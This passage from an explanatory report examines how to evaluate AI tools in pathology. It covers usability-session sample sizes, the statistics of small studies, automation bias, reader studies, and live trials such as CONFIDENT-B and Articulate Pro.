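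An average also doesn't show how much problems differ in the share of users they affect. Suppose half of a tool's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%. The average is again 31%, but five users would find only about 54% of the problems, and 15 users about 63%, because later participants mostly run into the same common problems as the first few.

How many problems a small study finds also depends on who happens to take part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%, and every group of 20 found at least 95%.

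Part of the dispute is about what the 85% refers to. Nobody knows how many problems a tool has, so no team can say it has found 85% of them. According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, the figure applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only for the tasks tested.

Missing usability problems matters more in medicine than on most websites. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, consider finding 80% of problems a common target for consumer products and 97% a suitable one for medical devices. They argue that no number of participants chosen in advance can guarantee reaching the target, and they criticise regulators' fixed minimums for the same reason. They propose re-estimating *p*, the average chance that one participant reveals a given problem, after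 each participant and continuing until the estimated share of problems found reaches the target.

The estimate has to allow for problems that nobody has seen yet. If many of the known problems have affected only one participant, more are probably waiting. One correction that Borsci and colleagues describe is

adjusted *p* = ½ × [*p* / (1 + *s*) + (*p* − 1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)],

where *s* is the share of the known problems that only one participant has run into. Suppose 12 pathologists find 20 problems and the average problem affects three of them, so that *p* is 0.25. The first formula then implies that the team has found 97% of the problems and can stop. But if eight of the 20 problems affected only one person, *s* is 0.4 and the adjusted *p* is about 0.17. The estimated share falls to 89%, and the team would need about 20 participants to reach 97%.

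Even this is probably optimistic, because it still treats all problems as equally easy to find. *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* (2013) reports a test of a prototype pump with 34 users. A model that let some problems be harder to find than others fitted the results much better than earlier models did. Users found a smaller share of the problems than much of the literature predicts, and the results were very unstable at small and moderate sample sizes.

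A manufacturer can also choose the number of participants by comparing the cost of testing one more person with the expected cost of the errors that would otherwise be missed. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* applied this method to an adrenaline autoinjector and, after the first 20 participants, estimated an optimal sample size of 100. A pathology prototype is unlikely to attract 100 pathologists, but a small team can still apply the reasoning by designing its few sessions around the failures that would harm patients most.

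Testing a prototype with five pathologists per round is a reasonable way to find the obvious faults, provided the team fixes them and tests again, but it's a poor basis for concluding that no serious faults remain.

### What xPath's results support

Measuring an effect is harder. Pathologists graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath, compared with 7 of 12 with the plain viewer. Gu and colleagues conclude that pathologists could grade more accurately with xPath. They report statistical tests of the times and ratings, but none of accuracy.

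A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives 32% to 81% for the viewer and 64% to 95% for xPath. The observed result was 27 percentage points better with xPath, but the interval for that difference runs from about 4 points worse to 55 points better.

Given 24 right and eight wrong grades in total, chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as this one about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.12), which is above the usual limit of 5%. The result also depends heavily on single readings. If one more grade with the viewer had been right, the *p*-value would have been 0.38.

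The 32 readings came from 12 people, some of whom supplied several, and covered six test cases. These calculations treat the readings as if 32 people had each read a different case. A team learns less from four readings by one pathologist than from one reading by each of four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The numbers are better evidence that xPath didn't make grading much worse. This is also closer to the team's original prediction that grades would be as accurate as with the viewer. If the team had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 10 points, the lower end of the interval, a loss of 4 points, would have met that limit, at least before allowing for repeated readers and cases.

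A study would need about 40 independent readings per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 58% to 85%, and about 250 per system for a rise from 75% to 85%. But a small study can detect very large effects. NaviPath's 15 participants typically found 60% of the dividing cells with the tool and 14% without it, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

xPath's ratings have a different statistical problem. The team compared them with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is for two separate groups, but the same 12 people had rated both systems. A signed-rank test would have used the difference between each person's two ratings. The conclusion would probably have been the same, since the ratings were far apart and all 12 people preferred xPath. The choice of test matters more for reading time, where the rank-sum test gave a *p*-value of 0.050, right at the usual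 limit.

The choice of test can't explain the average effort rating of 0.91 on a scale that supposedly started at 1. If 12 people gave whole-number ratings, the ratings must have added up to about 11, so at least one person must have answered 0. Publishing all 12 ratings in a small table would let readers check this.

### When nobody makes the mistake

Gu and colleagues saw no automation bias among the eight pathologists who used Impetus. They suggest that participants often didn't trust the imperfect AI, and that it helped to leave the diagnosis to the pathologist when the AI's confidence was low. Both explanations are plausible, but with only eight participants, the lack of observed bias may be due to chance.

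If a share *q* of pathologists is prone to the bias, the chance that none of eight shows it is (1 − *q*)⁸. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31.

Even if 31% of pathologists were prone to automation bias, about one in 20 studies of this size would include none of them. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to about 31%.

This limit assumes that every participant had a chance to follow a wrong suggestion and that the researchers would have noticed anyone who did. Gu and colleagues describe no specific measure of automation bias. If observation alone caught only half of the people who showed this bias, the upper limit would double to about 62%.

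Counting readings instead of participants makes the evidence look much stronger. The eight participants each read 12 slides with Impetus, and if nobody followed the AI into a mistake in those 96 readings, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes would be about 3%. But the 96 readings include slides where the AI was right, so nobody could have made that mistake on them. Readings by the same person also aren't independent, since a pathologist who distrusts the AI on one slide will probably distrust it on the next.

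The test of the imaginary second reader for lymph nodes has the same problem. The tool failed if any of the ten pathologists withdrew a correct tumour mark in 20 total opportunities. A tool that passed could still lead pathologists to do this up to 14% of the time, or more if each person's two readings were alike, so a pass doesn't show that the failure is rare. The strict limit is still useful because one withdrawn mark shows that the failure can happen.

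If no participant makes a particular mistake, a team can quickly estimate the upper limit on its rate by dividing 3 by the number of participants who had an opportunity to make it. This estimate is slightly too high for small groups (25% for 12 people, where the exact limit is 22%). To bring the limit below 5%, a team would need 59 participants, none of whom made the mistake.

### Readers and cases both add uncertainty

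A tool may help some pathologists more than others, and more on some slides than on others, so the average benefit a study finds depends on which pathologists and slides it included.

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case with both systems. If there are *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the average difference in accuracy is approximately

*V*(reader) / *R* + *V*(case) / *C* + *V*(rest) / (*R* × *C*).

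*V*(reader) measures how much the tool's benefit varies between readers, *V*(case) how much it varies between cases, and *V*(rest) the remaining variation, including a pathologist's inconsistency from one reading to the next. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

For illustration, suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between readers and 20 between cases, with 60 for the rest.

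| Readers | Cases | Readings per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 11.6 points |
| 12 | 60 | 720 | 5.5 points |
| 4 | 180 | 720 | 8.0 points |
| 120 | 6 | 720 | 8.6 points |

The last three studies take the same number of readings, but the one with a reasonable number of both readers and cases is the most precise. With four readers, the standard error can't fall below 7.5 points however many slides they read, because extra cases don't reduce the first term. The four may be people whom the tool suits unusually well. If 120 pathologists read the same six slides, one odd slide could distort everyone's results.

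How much this matters depends on whom the claim is about. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool helps its four pathologists can ignore the first term and have them read many cases, but a company that wants to sell the tool to other hospitals can't ignore that term.

The plan for 12 readers and xPath's six cases isn't fully crossed, because no one reads the same case twice. Analysing it would require a statistical model with separate terms for readers and cases. Even then, two cases of each grade would be very weak evidence about meningiomas in general.

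### Biases that a larger sample won't remove

More readers and cases reduce random error, but a bias pushes the results in the same direction however many people take part. xPath's participants gave it an average of 5.83 out of 7 for reducing their workload, with a margin of error of about 0.65. With 1,200 similar participants, the margin would be about 0.06. If politeness had added a full point to everyone's rating, the larger study's average would still be a point too high, but the smaller margin would make it look more trustworthy.

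Participants would have less reason to be polite if outsiders ran the sessions. Comparing two versions of the AI tool, as SMILY's team did, would have the same effect.

Developers' hopes for their tool also influence how they interpret the sessions. When a pathologist hesitates over a button, the person who designed it may conclude that the pathologist needs more training, while an outsider may conclude that the button is confusing. Someone outside the team can help reduce this bias by coding the sessions, especially if they don't know what the team predicted.

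Relying on volunteers is another source of bias. Pathologists who answer a recruitment message are probably more curious about AI than those who ignore it, and a larger mailing would mostly bring in more of the same kind of volunteer. A team can learn more by inviting everyone in one department and reporting how many declined and why.

Pathologists who know that researchers are recording every movement may search more carefully than usual. If this makes them more accurate with the plain viewer, the AI can improve their accuracy less. They may also check the AI's suggestions more thoroughly, which would lead the team to underestimate over-reliance. The team could leave the tool with a few participants for a week, with their consent to log its use, and compare how much of each slide they examine alone with how much they examined in the session.

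Novelty can raise a tool's ratings, while lack of practice slows people down. A second session with the same participants a few weeks later would show whether either effect fades.

A short session can also change how people search. One participant in Gu and colleagues' study of xPath said, "I just went to the areas that the system suggested," and would have looked at the other areas if there had been more time. Time pressure may therefore have caused some of the over-reliance that the team observed, and testing 50 more pathologists under the same pressure might well have produced the same result.

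Extra participants cannot make up for hand-picked cases, since they would all read the same tissue. A team that wants to know how the tool performs in routine work should take consecutive cases from a hospital's files, including unremarkable ones.

### Why small studies are still worth doing

Gu and colleagues reasonably defend their small sample because their participants are highly specialised, busy and very hard to recruit. If every prototype had to be tested with 60 brain pathology specialists, most would either never be built or reach hospitals without anyone having watched a specialist use them. It would also be wasteful to test an early version with many scarce experts if a handful could show that it needs rebuilding.

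Evaluators can identify some faults without statistics, such as the one that undid pathologists' typed entries in the British skin cancer study. It is much better to find such a fault on a test case than in patients' reports.

A team with 12 pathologists can learn more from them by running three rounds of four and fixing the tool after each. Four people have a 77% chance of revealing a problem that affects 31% of users, and the next four can show whether the fix worked. But each round tests a different version, so the team can't combine the results into one estimate of accuracy. It has to decide beforehand whether to use the sessions to improve the tool or to measure its accuracy.

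Experts are scarce, which justifies a small study but doesn't make its estimates more precise. The table below assumes an ordinary work session in which each person reads only a few cases.

| Claim | 8 participants | 12 participants | 15 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This fault can happen" | Yes, after one clear sighting | Yes, after one clear sighting | Yes, after one clear sighting |
| "We would have seen a problem that affects 31% of pathologists" | 95% chance | 99% chance | More than 99% chance |
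| "We would have seen a problem that affects 10% of pathologists" | 57% chance | 72% chance | 79% chance |
| "Nobody made this mistake, so few pathologists would" | Up to 31% might | Up to 22% might | Up to 18% might |
| "Most pathologists like these prefer the tool" | Only if all 8 do | Only if at least 10 do | Only if at least 12 do |
| "The tool raises accuracy by 10 points" | No | No | No |

The numbers for preference are the smallest majorities that would arise less than 5% of the time if people had no real preference. They don't account for people stating a preference out of politeness, so even 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks.

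Work sessions could show a gain in accuracy if each pathologist read many more cases. With the variation assumed above, having 15 pathologists each read 60 cases with both systems would reduce the standard error to about 5 points, just low enough to detect a 10-point gain. At xPath's pace of six or seven minutes a case, that would take each of them about 13 hours.

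## Moving from work sessions to reader studies and routine practice

Thirteen hours of reading is too much for a work session, but pathologists can manage it in a reader study by reading in short sittings over several weeks. Whether a reader study should come next depends on which questions remain after the work sessions.

If pathologists had trouble using the interface, the team should fix it and hold more sessions, because a reader study of a faulty tool wastes many more people's time. If the tool worked but the team doesn't know whether it improves diagnoses, a reader study can measure the difference on stored slides, where a mistake can't harm a patient. If the team doubts the tool will work with a hospital's own scanners and computers, silent deployment can show whether the AI's results are correct and ready in time. Only live use can show whether pathologists order fewer stains or patients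 get their reports sooner.

### Reader studies

In a crossover reader study, every pathologist reads every case twice, once with AI and once without, with a washout period in between. The team should decide at random who starts with the AI, as Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues did for their eight pathologists. The study also needs many readers and many cases, because variation among readers and variation among cases both add uncertainty to the results.

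If the tool is used as a second reader, pathologists can do the unaided and aided readings in one sitting. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, a study of stomach biopsies, pathologists put each sample into one of five groups, then immediately classified it again with the AI's help. With this design, some corrections may come from the second look rather than from the AI.

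In a recent reader study, *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested an app from the Danish company Visiopharm that looks for metastases in lymph nodes. Its developers had trained it on breast and colon cancer, and the study tested whether it also worked for tumours from other organs. Five senior pathologists and a resident read 172 slides, 69 of them with metastases, in three rounds at least two weeks apart.

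| Average per reader | H&E alone | H&E with AI | H&E with antibody stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per slide | 54.7 seconds | 42.1 seconds | 26.2 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 88.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.6% |

Pathologists were 23% faster with the AI and about as accurate as before. They were even faster and made fewer mistakes with the antibody stain, although a stain costs money and delays the report.

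Everyone read the slides in the order shown in the table, and each round was faster than the last, but practice alone could produce that pattern. *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* describes a study with the same weakness. Its authors doubt that anyone could remember 200 scores for four weeks, and they point out that the improvement differed between markers and wasn't limited to novices. These arguments are reasonable for scores but weaker for reading time, because people get faster at a task even if they remember none of the cases.

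The statistics in the Ohio study also need care. With six readers, the smallest *p*-value a signed-rank test can give is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, which happens when all six change in the same direction. Vazzano and colleagues multiplied their *p*-values by three to account for their three comparisons, so no result for accuracy, sensitivity or specificity, which they compared across the six readers, could fall below 0.094. They report 0.094 for sensitivity with the stain compared with the AI, so all six readers must have found more metastases with the stain. Yet they call all three measures comparable because no difference was statistically significant. The evidence that AI left accuracy unchanged is better, since the two averages were almost identical.

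The slides were probably easier than those in routine practice, because the team left out slides with poor staining, dead tissue or an uncertain diagnosis. The AI's map also helped to determine the reference diagnosis, which may have favoured the AI slightly.

Researchers should publish each reader's result for each case so that others can check and combine the findings. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, found no study that had done this. Its authors warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow as a result.

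### Eight pathologists and 99 skin lesions

A reader study can include enough cases to show that a tool helps with one kind of diagnosis and not with others, but it may still have few cases of each kind. In *Computer-Aided Assessment of Melanocytic Lesions by Means of a Mitosis Algorithm*, Sturm, Creytens and colleagues (2022) tested software that marks dividing cells. Eight pathologists used it on 99 growths of pigment cells: 35 harmless moles, four intermediate lesions and 60 melanomas. Ten of the melanomas were nevoid, meaning they looked much like ordinary moles. A dividing cell in the dermis, the deeper layer of the skin, is a warning sign in such lesions.

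The pathologists read all the slides without AI, then read them again with AI at least two months later. On the 89 lesions that weren't nevoid melanomas, they agreed with the reference diagnosis in 90% of readings without AI and 89% with it. On the ten nevoid melanomas, agreement rose from 68% without AI to 75% with it.

That rise amounts to six more correct readings out of 80. Two pathologists gained seven between them, one lost three, and the other five gained two in total. Six of the eight had read the same nevoid melanomas on screen in an earlier study. Their agreement rose from 52% in that study to 65% in the first round of this one, both without AI, and then to 73% with AI. Familiarity with the cases or chance could therefore explain the whole improvement with AI.

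The pathologist who improved most on the nevoid melanomas got worse on the other lesions, where agreement fell from 84% to 76%. With the AI, this pathologist wrongly changed eight diagnoses from benign to intermediate. The marks may simply have made the pathologist more suspicious of every lesion, which catches more melanomas but also causes false alarms on harmless moles.

Some evidence suggests that the software helped. In two of the nevoid melanomas, five readings changed from benign to malignant, and the pathologists cited real dividing cells that the AI had marked. Across the other lesions, though, three pathologists reported many more dividing cells in the dermis with AI, and a review found that they had often mistaken dividing inflammatory cells for tumour cells.

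The software was developed for breast cancer, and it marked 2,868 objects, including specks of pigment. Before the other pathologists saw the slides, one of the researchers removed the obvious mistakes by hand, leaving 825 marks. Sturm and colleagues accept that the unfiltered tool would be impractical. Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, conclude from the study that such software may help in particularly difficult cases like nevoid melanoma. Ten cases are too few to support much more than a new study. That study should include many nevoid melanomas and many moles that resemble them, and half the pathologists should start with the AI.

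### Early live evaluation and DECIDE-AI

A reader study, like a work session, leaves out much of a pathologist's normal work. A small live evaluation includes that work, with few enough patients for the team to watch every case closely.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a guideline for reporting this kind of study. It is a checklist for researchers, so it doesn't set a minimum number of users or a standard the tool must meet. Four parts of it follow naturally from work sessions.

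Researchers report which users took part, how they were recruited, how experienced they were and what training they had. They describe when the AI's output appeared, who made the final decision, how often people used the tool and how it changed the usual routine. They define serious errors in advance, then report mistakes by the AI, equipment faults, user mistakes and any harm to patients. They also report how often users disagreed with the AI and why, how people's use of the tool changed with experience, and any changes to the software during the study.

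The guideline is most useful before a study starts, because researchers can only report what they recorded. Browning and colleagues cite it in their study of prostate AI in three English hospitals, and they covered users and learning well. Their pathologists practised on about 20 cases and answered surveys at several points. But the researchers didn't systematically record technical failures, such as faulty scans or times when the AI was unavailable. They know only that 14 of 1,660 cases dropped out because of problems with the AI platform.

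Newer guidance for pathology deals mainly with checking the software before use. Deman and colleagues, who introduced prostate AI at the ZAS hospitals in Antwerp, describe guidelines from the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia that match the amount of checking to the risk. They found guidance from the College of American Pathologists less practical because it focuses on technical and statistical performance and includes little about training.

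The Antwerp laboratory tested its AI tool on 20 past cases, and its results matched the earlier diagnoses in all of them. With only 20 cases, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Deman and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is limited because pathologists always see the original tissue under the AI's marks. But pathologists in the French throat-biopsy study also saw the original tissue and still followed some of the AI's mistakes.

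### CONFIDENT-B

A sentinel node is the first lymph node to receive fluid from the area around a tumour. Surgeons remove it to find out whether a breast cancer has started to spread. At University Medical Center Utrecht, pathologists examine five H&E slides from each block of node tissue. If they see no tumour, they order antibody stains at about €25 each. About two-thirds of these nodes contain no tumour, so most of the money spent on stains goes on confirming that a node is clear.

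*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial, which tested whether AI could reduce this staining. The trial used the same Visiopharm app as the Ohio study. From September 2022 to May 2023, the laboratory switched between reading with and without AI every two weeks, because the pathologists thought switching from case to case would be impractical. They read 100 specimens with AI and 90 without.

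In both groups, pathologists still ordered stains whenever they saw no tumour on the H&E slides. The AI could therefore save stains only by helping them see a metastasis they would otherwise have needed stains to find. Only 59 of the 190 specimens contained tumour, so the main comparison is much smaller than the full study.

| Largest deposit | Stains needed to find it, with AI | Stains needed to find it, without AI |
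|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 of 11 specimens | 7 of 7 |
| Micrometastasis | 2 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Macrometastasis | 0 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| All | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

The overall difference was small, with a relative risk of needing stains of 0.91 with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 1.65, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. But by chance the AI group contained more of the tiniest deposits, which are hard to see with or without AI. After adjusting for size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues calculated a relative risk of 0.68, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.88. They had identified size as a likely source of bias beforehand, and the adjustment makes sense, but the trial's main result depends on it. The clearest gain comes from 24 specimens with micrometastases.

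Pathologists used 85 stains to find the metastases in the AI group and 150 in the other group, or €85 and €110 per specimen with tumour. The researchers estimate that AI saved about €3,000 over the trial, roughly 9% of what staining would have cost without it, before counting the price of the software. Despite this saving, a larger share of specimens in the AI group needed stains under the trial's rule (about 85 of 100, compared with about 71 of the 90 read without AI), because more of the AI group's nodes happened to be clear.

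To save much more, the hospital would have to stop staining some of the nodes that look clear. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose this for patients who had no drug treatment before surgery, and estimate savings of €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens. In these patients, isolated tumour cells don't usually affect treatment, but micrometastases do. The AI marked 23 of the trial's 24 micrometastases, and the one it missed lay in burnt tissue. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. One pathologist also overlooked a micrometastasis that the software had outlined in its colours for low and medium suspicion, possibly because there were about ten marks on each slide, most of them in the low-suspicion colour.

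The trial couldn't detect the opposite mistake. When a pathologist reported tumour on an H&E slide, nobody ordered a stain to confirm it. If the AI had persuaded someone that harmless cells were a metastasis, the researchers would have counted the case as one where AI had avoided the need for stains. The team cites an earlier study of the same app in which such mistakes were very rare, but staining a random sample of the positive cases would have been a better check.

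### Where the 3 minutes 41 seconds came from

Pathologists in CONFIDENT-B took 3 minutes 41 seconds to read a specimen's H&E slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. A researcher sat next to them with a stopwatch for a few weeks and timed 27 of the 190 specimens, 15 with AI and 12 without. One pathologist read 23 of the timed specimens and another read four, three of them with AI, so the comparison is mostly between different specimens read by one person.

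The specimens read with AI had more slides, 11.7 on average compared with 7.5, so the difference in time per slide is even larger. Reading a slide took about 19 seconds with AI and 49 without, a reduction of around 60%. In the Ohio study, which had six readers, the same app reduced the time per slide by 23%.

Differences between specimens may explain part of this gap. A pathologist who finds a large metastasis on the first slide can go through the others quickly, and the published times don't separate specimens with tumour from clear ones. The pathologist and the researcher with the stopwatch also knew when the AI was on. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues advise caution, noting that pathologists might read the H&E slides more carefully if they couldn't rely on stains to catch what they missed. They would also have preferred to time every case automatically. A viewer that logs when a specimen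 opens and closes could have done this for all five pathologists.

The same laboratory found no time saving when it tried AI on prostate biopsies. In *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report a median of 139 seconds per H&E slide with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Pathologists rated their confidence as high or very high in 80% of cases with AI and 56% without.

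In that trial, the risk of needing antibody stains per patient found to have cancer was 45% lower with AI. However, the two groups followed different rules for ordering stains. Without AI, pathologists read the H&E slides together with antibody stains. With AI, they started with H&E and ordered stains only when they needed them, though always for slides that looked benign. A laboratory could probably avoid some of those stains by changing its ordering rule, without buying AI. To find out how many, a trial would need a third group that followed the new rule without AI.

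### Routine use in Antwerp

The Antwerp hospitals made a commercial prostate tool, Galen Prostate, part of their daily work rather than running a trial. Deman and colleagues compared 526 cases from 2024 with 528 from 2023.

| Average per case | 2023, without AI | 2024, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody-stained slides, January to March | 2.98 | 2.26 |
| Antibody-stained slides, April to December | 2.89 | 2.13 |
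| Days to first report, January to March | 1.65 | 1.94 |
| Days to first report, April to December | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Staining fell by about a quarter straight away and stayed lower. (The paper describes the drop as about a third, but its averages don't support this.) Reporting took seven hours longer at first, then nine hours less.

Neither the early delay nor the later saving in reporting time is strong evidence about the AI. Some of the delay may have come from pathologists learning the tool, but reporting time also changed by more than ten hours within 2023, when nobody was using AI. Deman and colleagues explain that early 2023 was unusually fast because more prostate specialists were on site than at any other time in the study. The fall in staining is more convincing because it was similar in both parts of the year, while staining had barely changed during 2023.

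The Antwerp account also covers work that never comes up in a session. The laboratory set up a separate server so that sending images to the AI wouldn't slow down the normal viewer. It had to assess the risks of sending patients' data to an outside company. It also connected the AI to its own records so that results went directly into the report once a pathologist had approved them. Money can be an obstacle too, because Belgian health insurers pay laboratories for antibody stains but not for AI. A laboratory that orders fewer stains could therefore lose income while paying for the software.

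### Articulate Pro

The English study of prostate AI, called Articulate Pro, was larger and introduced the tool, Paige Prostate, in stages. Browning and colleagues started in June 2022 and collected data for about two years. Pathologists first worked without AI, then tried it in a small pilot. Next, at two of the three hospitals, they recorded their own diagnosis for each case before seeing the AI's output. In the last stage, pathologists at all three hospitals could look at the output whenever they liked. They reported 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases with the AI.

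| Hospital | Cases needing antibody stains, without AI and with free use of AI | Change in average time to report (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39% and 24% | 30 hours less (20 to 41 hours less) |
| B | 26% and 14% | 6 hours more (8 hours less to 21 hours more) |
| C | 40% and 21% | 29 hours less (61 hours less to 3 hours more) |

Staining fell at all three hospitals, but the time to report clearly fell only at hospital A. At hospital B, a second pathologist checks every case and staff finish the reports in time for a meeting with the doctors who treat the patients, so reading faster doesn't necessarily get a report out sooner. Hospital C had fewer cases, and only two of its four pathologists in the last stage had also taken part in the first.

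These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for the mix of diagnoses and report no major changes in how the laboratories worked. Several of the study's authors are linked to Paige, which made the AI and helped design the study but took no part in analysing the data.

Of the 21 reports that changed after pathologists saw the AI's output, 19 had a change to the Grade Group. In ten of those, the final grade wasn't the one the AI had suggested. In one case, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3 and the AI suggested 4, but after a review the final grade was 2. The benefit came about because the AI's disagreement prompted a colleague to look again, and the colleague's judgement often decided the final grade. Some of these changes would probably have happened if a colleague had reviewed the same cases without any AI.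 A future study could test this by also sending a random sample of cases for a second opinion and counting how many reports change.

The live results look modest next to an earlier reader study of the same AI. According to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies in that study, and their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with AI, so they missed about one cancer in 29 instead of one in nine. In Articulate Pro, only one of 386 patients had a diagnosis changed from benign to cancer. The AI had fewer mistakes to correct there because the English pathologists were all specialists in urological pathology and could order stains or ask a colleague before they saw its output. A hospital where generalists read prostate biopsies might benefit more.

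### How the live results compare with the sessions

Pathologists took about a quarter longer to read with xPath and NaviPath than without them. The live studies don't show that this problem has gone away, because most did not time reading directly. The only direct timings come from two trials in Utrecht, where one found a saving based mostly on one pathologist and the other found none. The English and Belgian figures cover the whole wait for a report, including any stains, not just the time at the screen. If pathologists in a work session took longer to read with a tool but said they would order fewer stains, the longer readings would therefore be a poor reason to abandon it.

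Less is known about how AI tools affect pathologists' effort. The four Utrecht pathologists who used the lymph-node app rated it 4.25 out of 5 for making their work more enjoyable, which fits the favourable ratings from work sessions. This rating doesn't show whether they were less tired or made fewer mistakes at the end of the day.

Pathologists' trust in AI seems to grow with use. In the Impetus sessions, pathologists reread the slides that the AI had marked as negative with high confidence. In the English survey, all eight pathologists felt confident that a case with no AI flags would usually be benign.

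The results give less reason for confidence. When pathologists made their own diagnosis first, the AI flagged nothing in 54 cases, and 11 of these turned out to contain cancer or inconclusive areas. Nine had inconclusive areas, on which pathologists often disagree, and two had cancer. In the last stage, the figure fell to six of 120 cases, all of them inconclusive. But the reference diagnosis in that stage was the pathologist's own report, written with the AI's output available. If a pathologist overlooked a cancer because the AI hadn't flagged it, the researchers would have counted the AI as correct. To check for this, a hospital could have other pathologists reread a random sample of the unflagged cases without AI.

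### Choosing the next study

| What the session found | What remains in doubt | The next study |
|---|---|---|
| Several pathologists misread a button or a mark | Whether a new design solves the problem | Another round of sessions with four or five people |
| Pathologists got more of a few cases right, as with xPath | Whether chance or the quickest readers explain the gain | A crossover reader study with a random starting order |
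| The tool seemed to help with one difficult diagnosis | Whether it only made pathologists more suspicious | A reader study with many such cases and many harmless lookalikes |
| Readings took longer but felt easier | Whether practice removes the delay, and whether less effort prevents mistakes | A reader study with practice beforehand, several hours of reading at a time and automatic timing |
| Nobody followed a wrong suggestion | How often it would happen with more people and more AI errors | A reader study with planted errors |
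| The tool worked on images that the team had prepared | Whether it works on a hospital's own slides and finishes in time | Silent deployment |
| Pathologists fitted the tool into their routine | Whether it still fits when they are interrupted or waiting for stains | A small live evaluation planned with the DECIDE-AI checklist |
| Pathologists said they would order fewer stains | Whether they do, and whether they report more false cancers as a result | A live trial with the same staining rule in both groups and stains on a sample of positive cases |
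| Pathologists expected to report cases sooner | Whether the hospital's routine cancels out the saving | A live comparison over many months that also records who was on duty |
| Pathologists came to trust the AI's negative results | Whether they now overlook what it misses | Routine use, with regular rereading of unflagged cases without AI |
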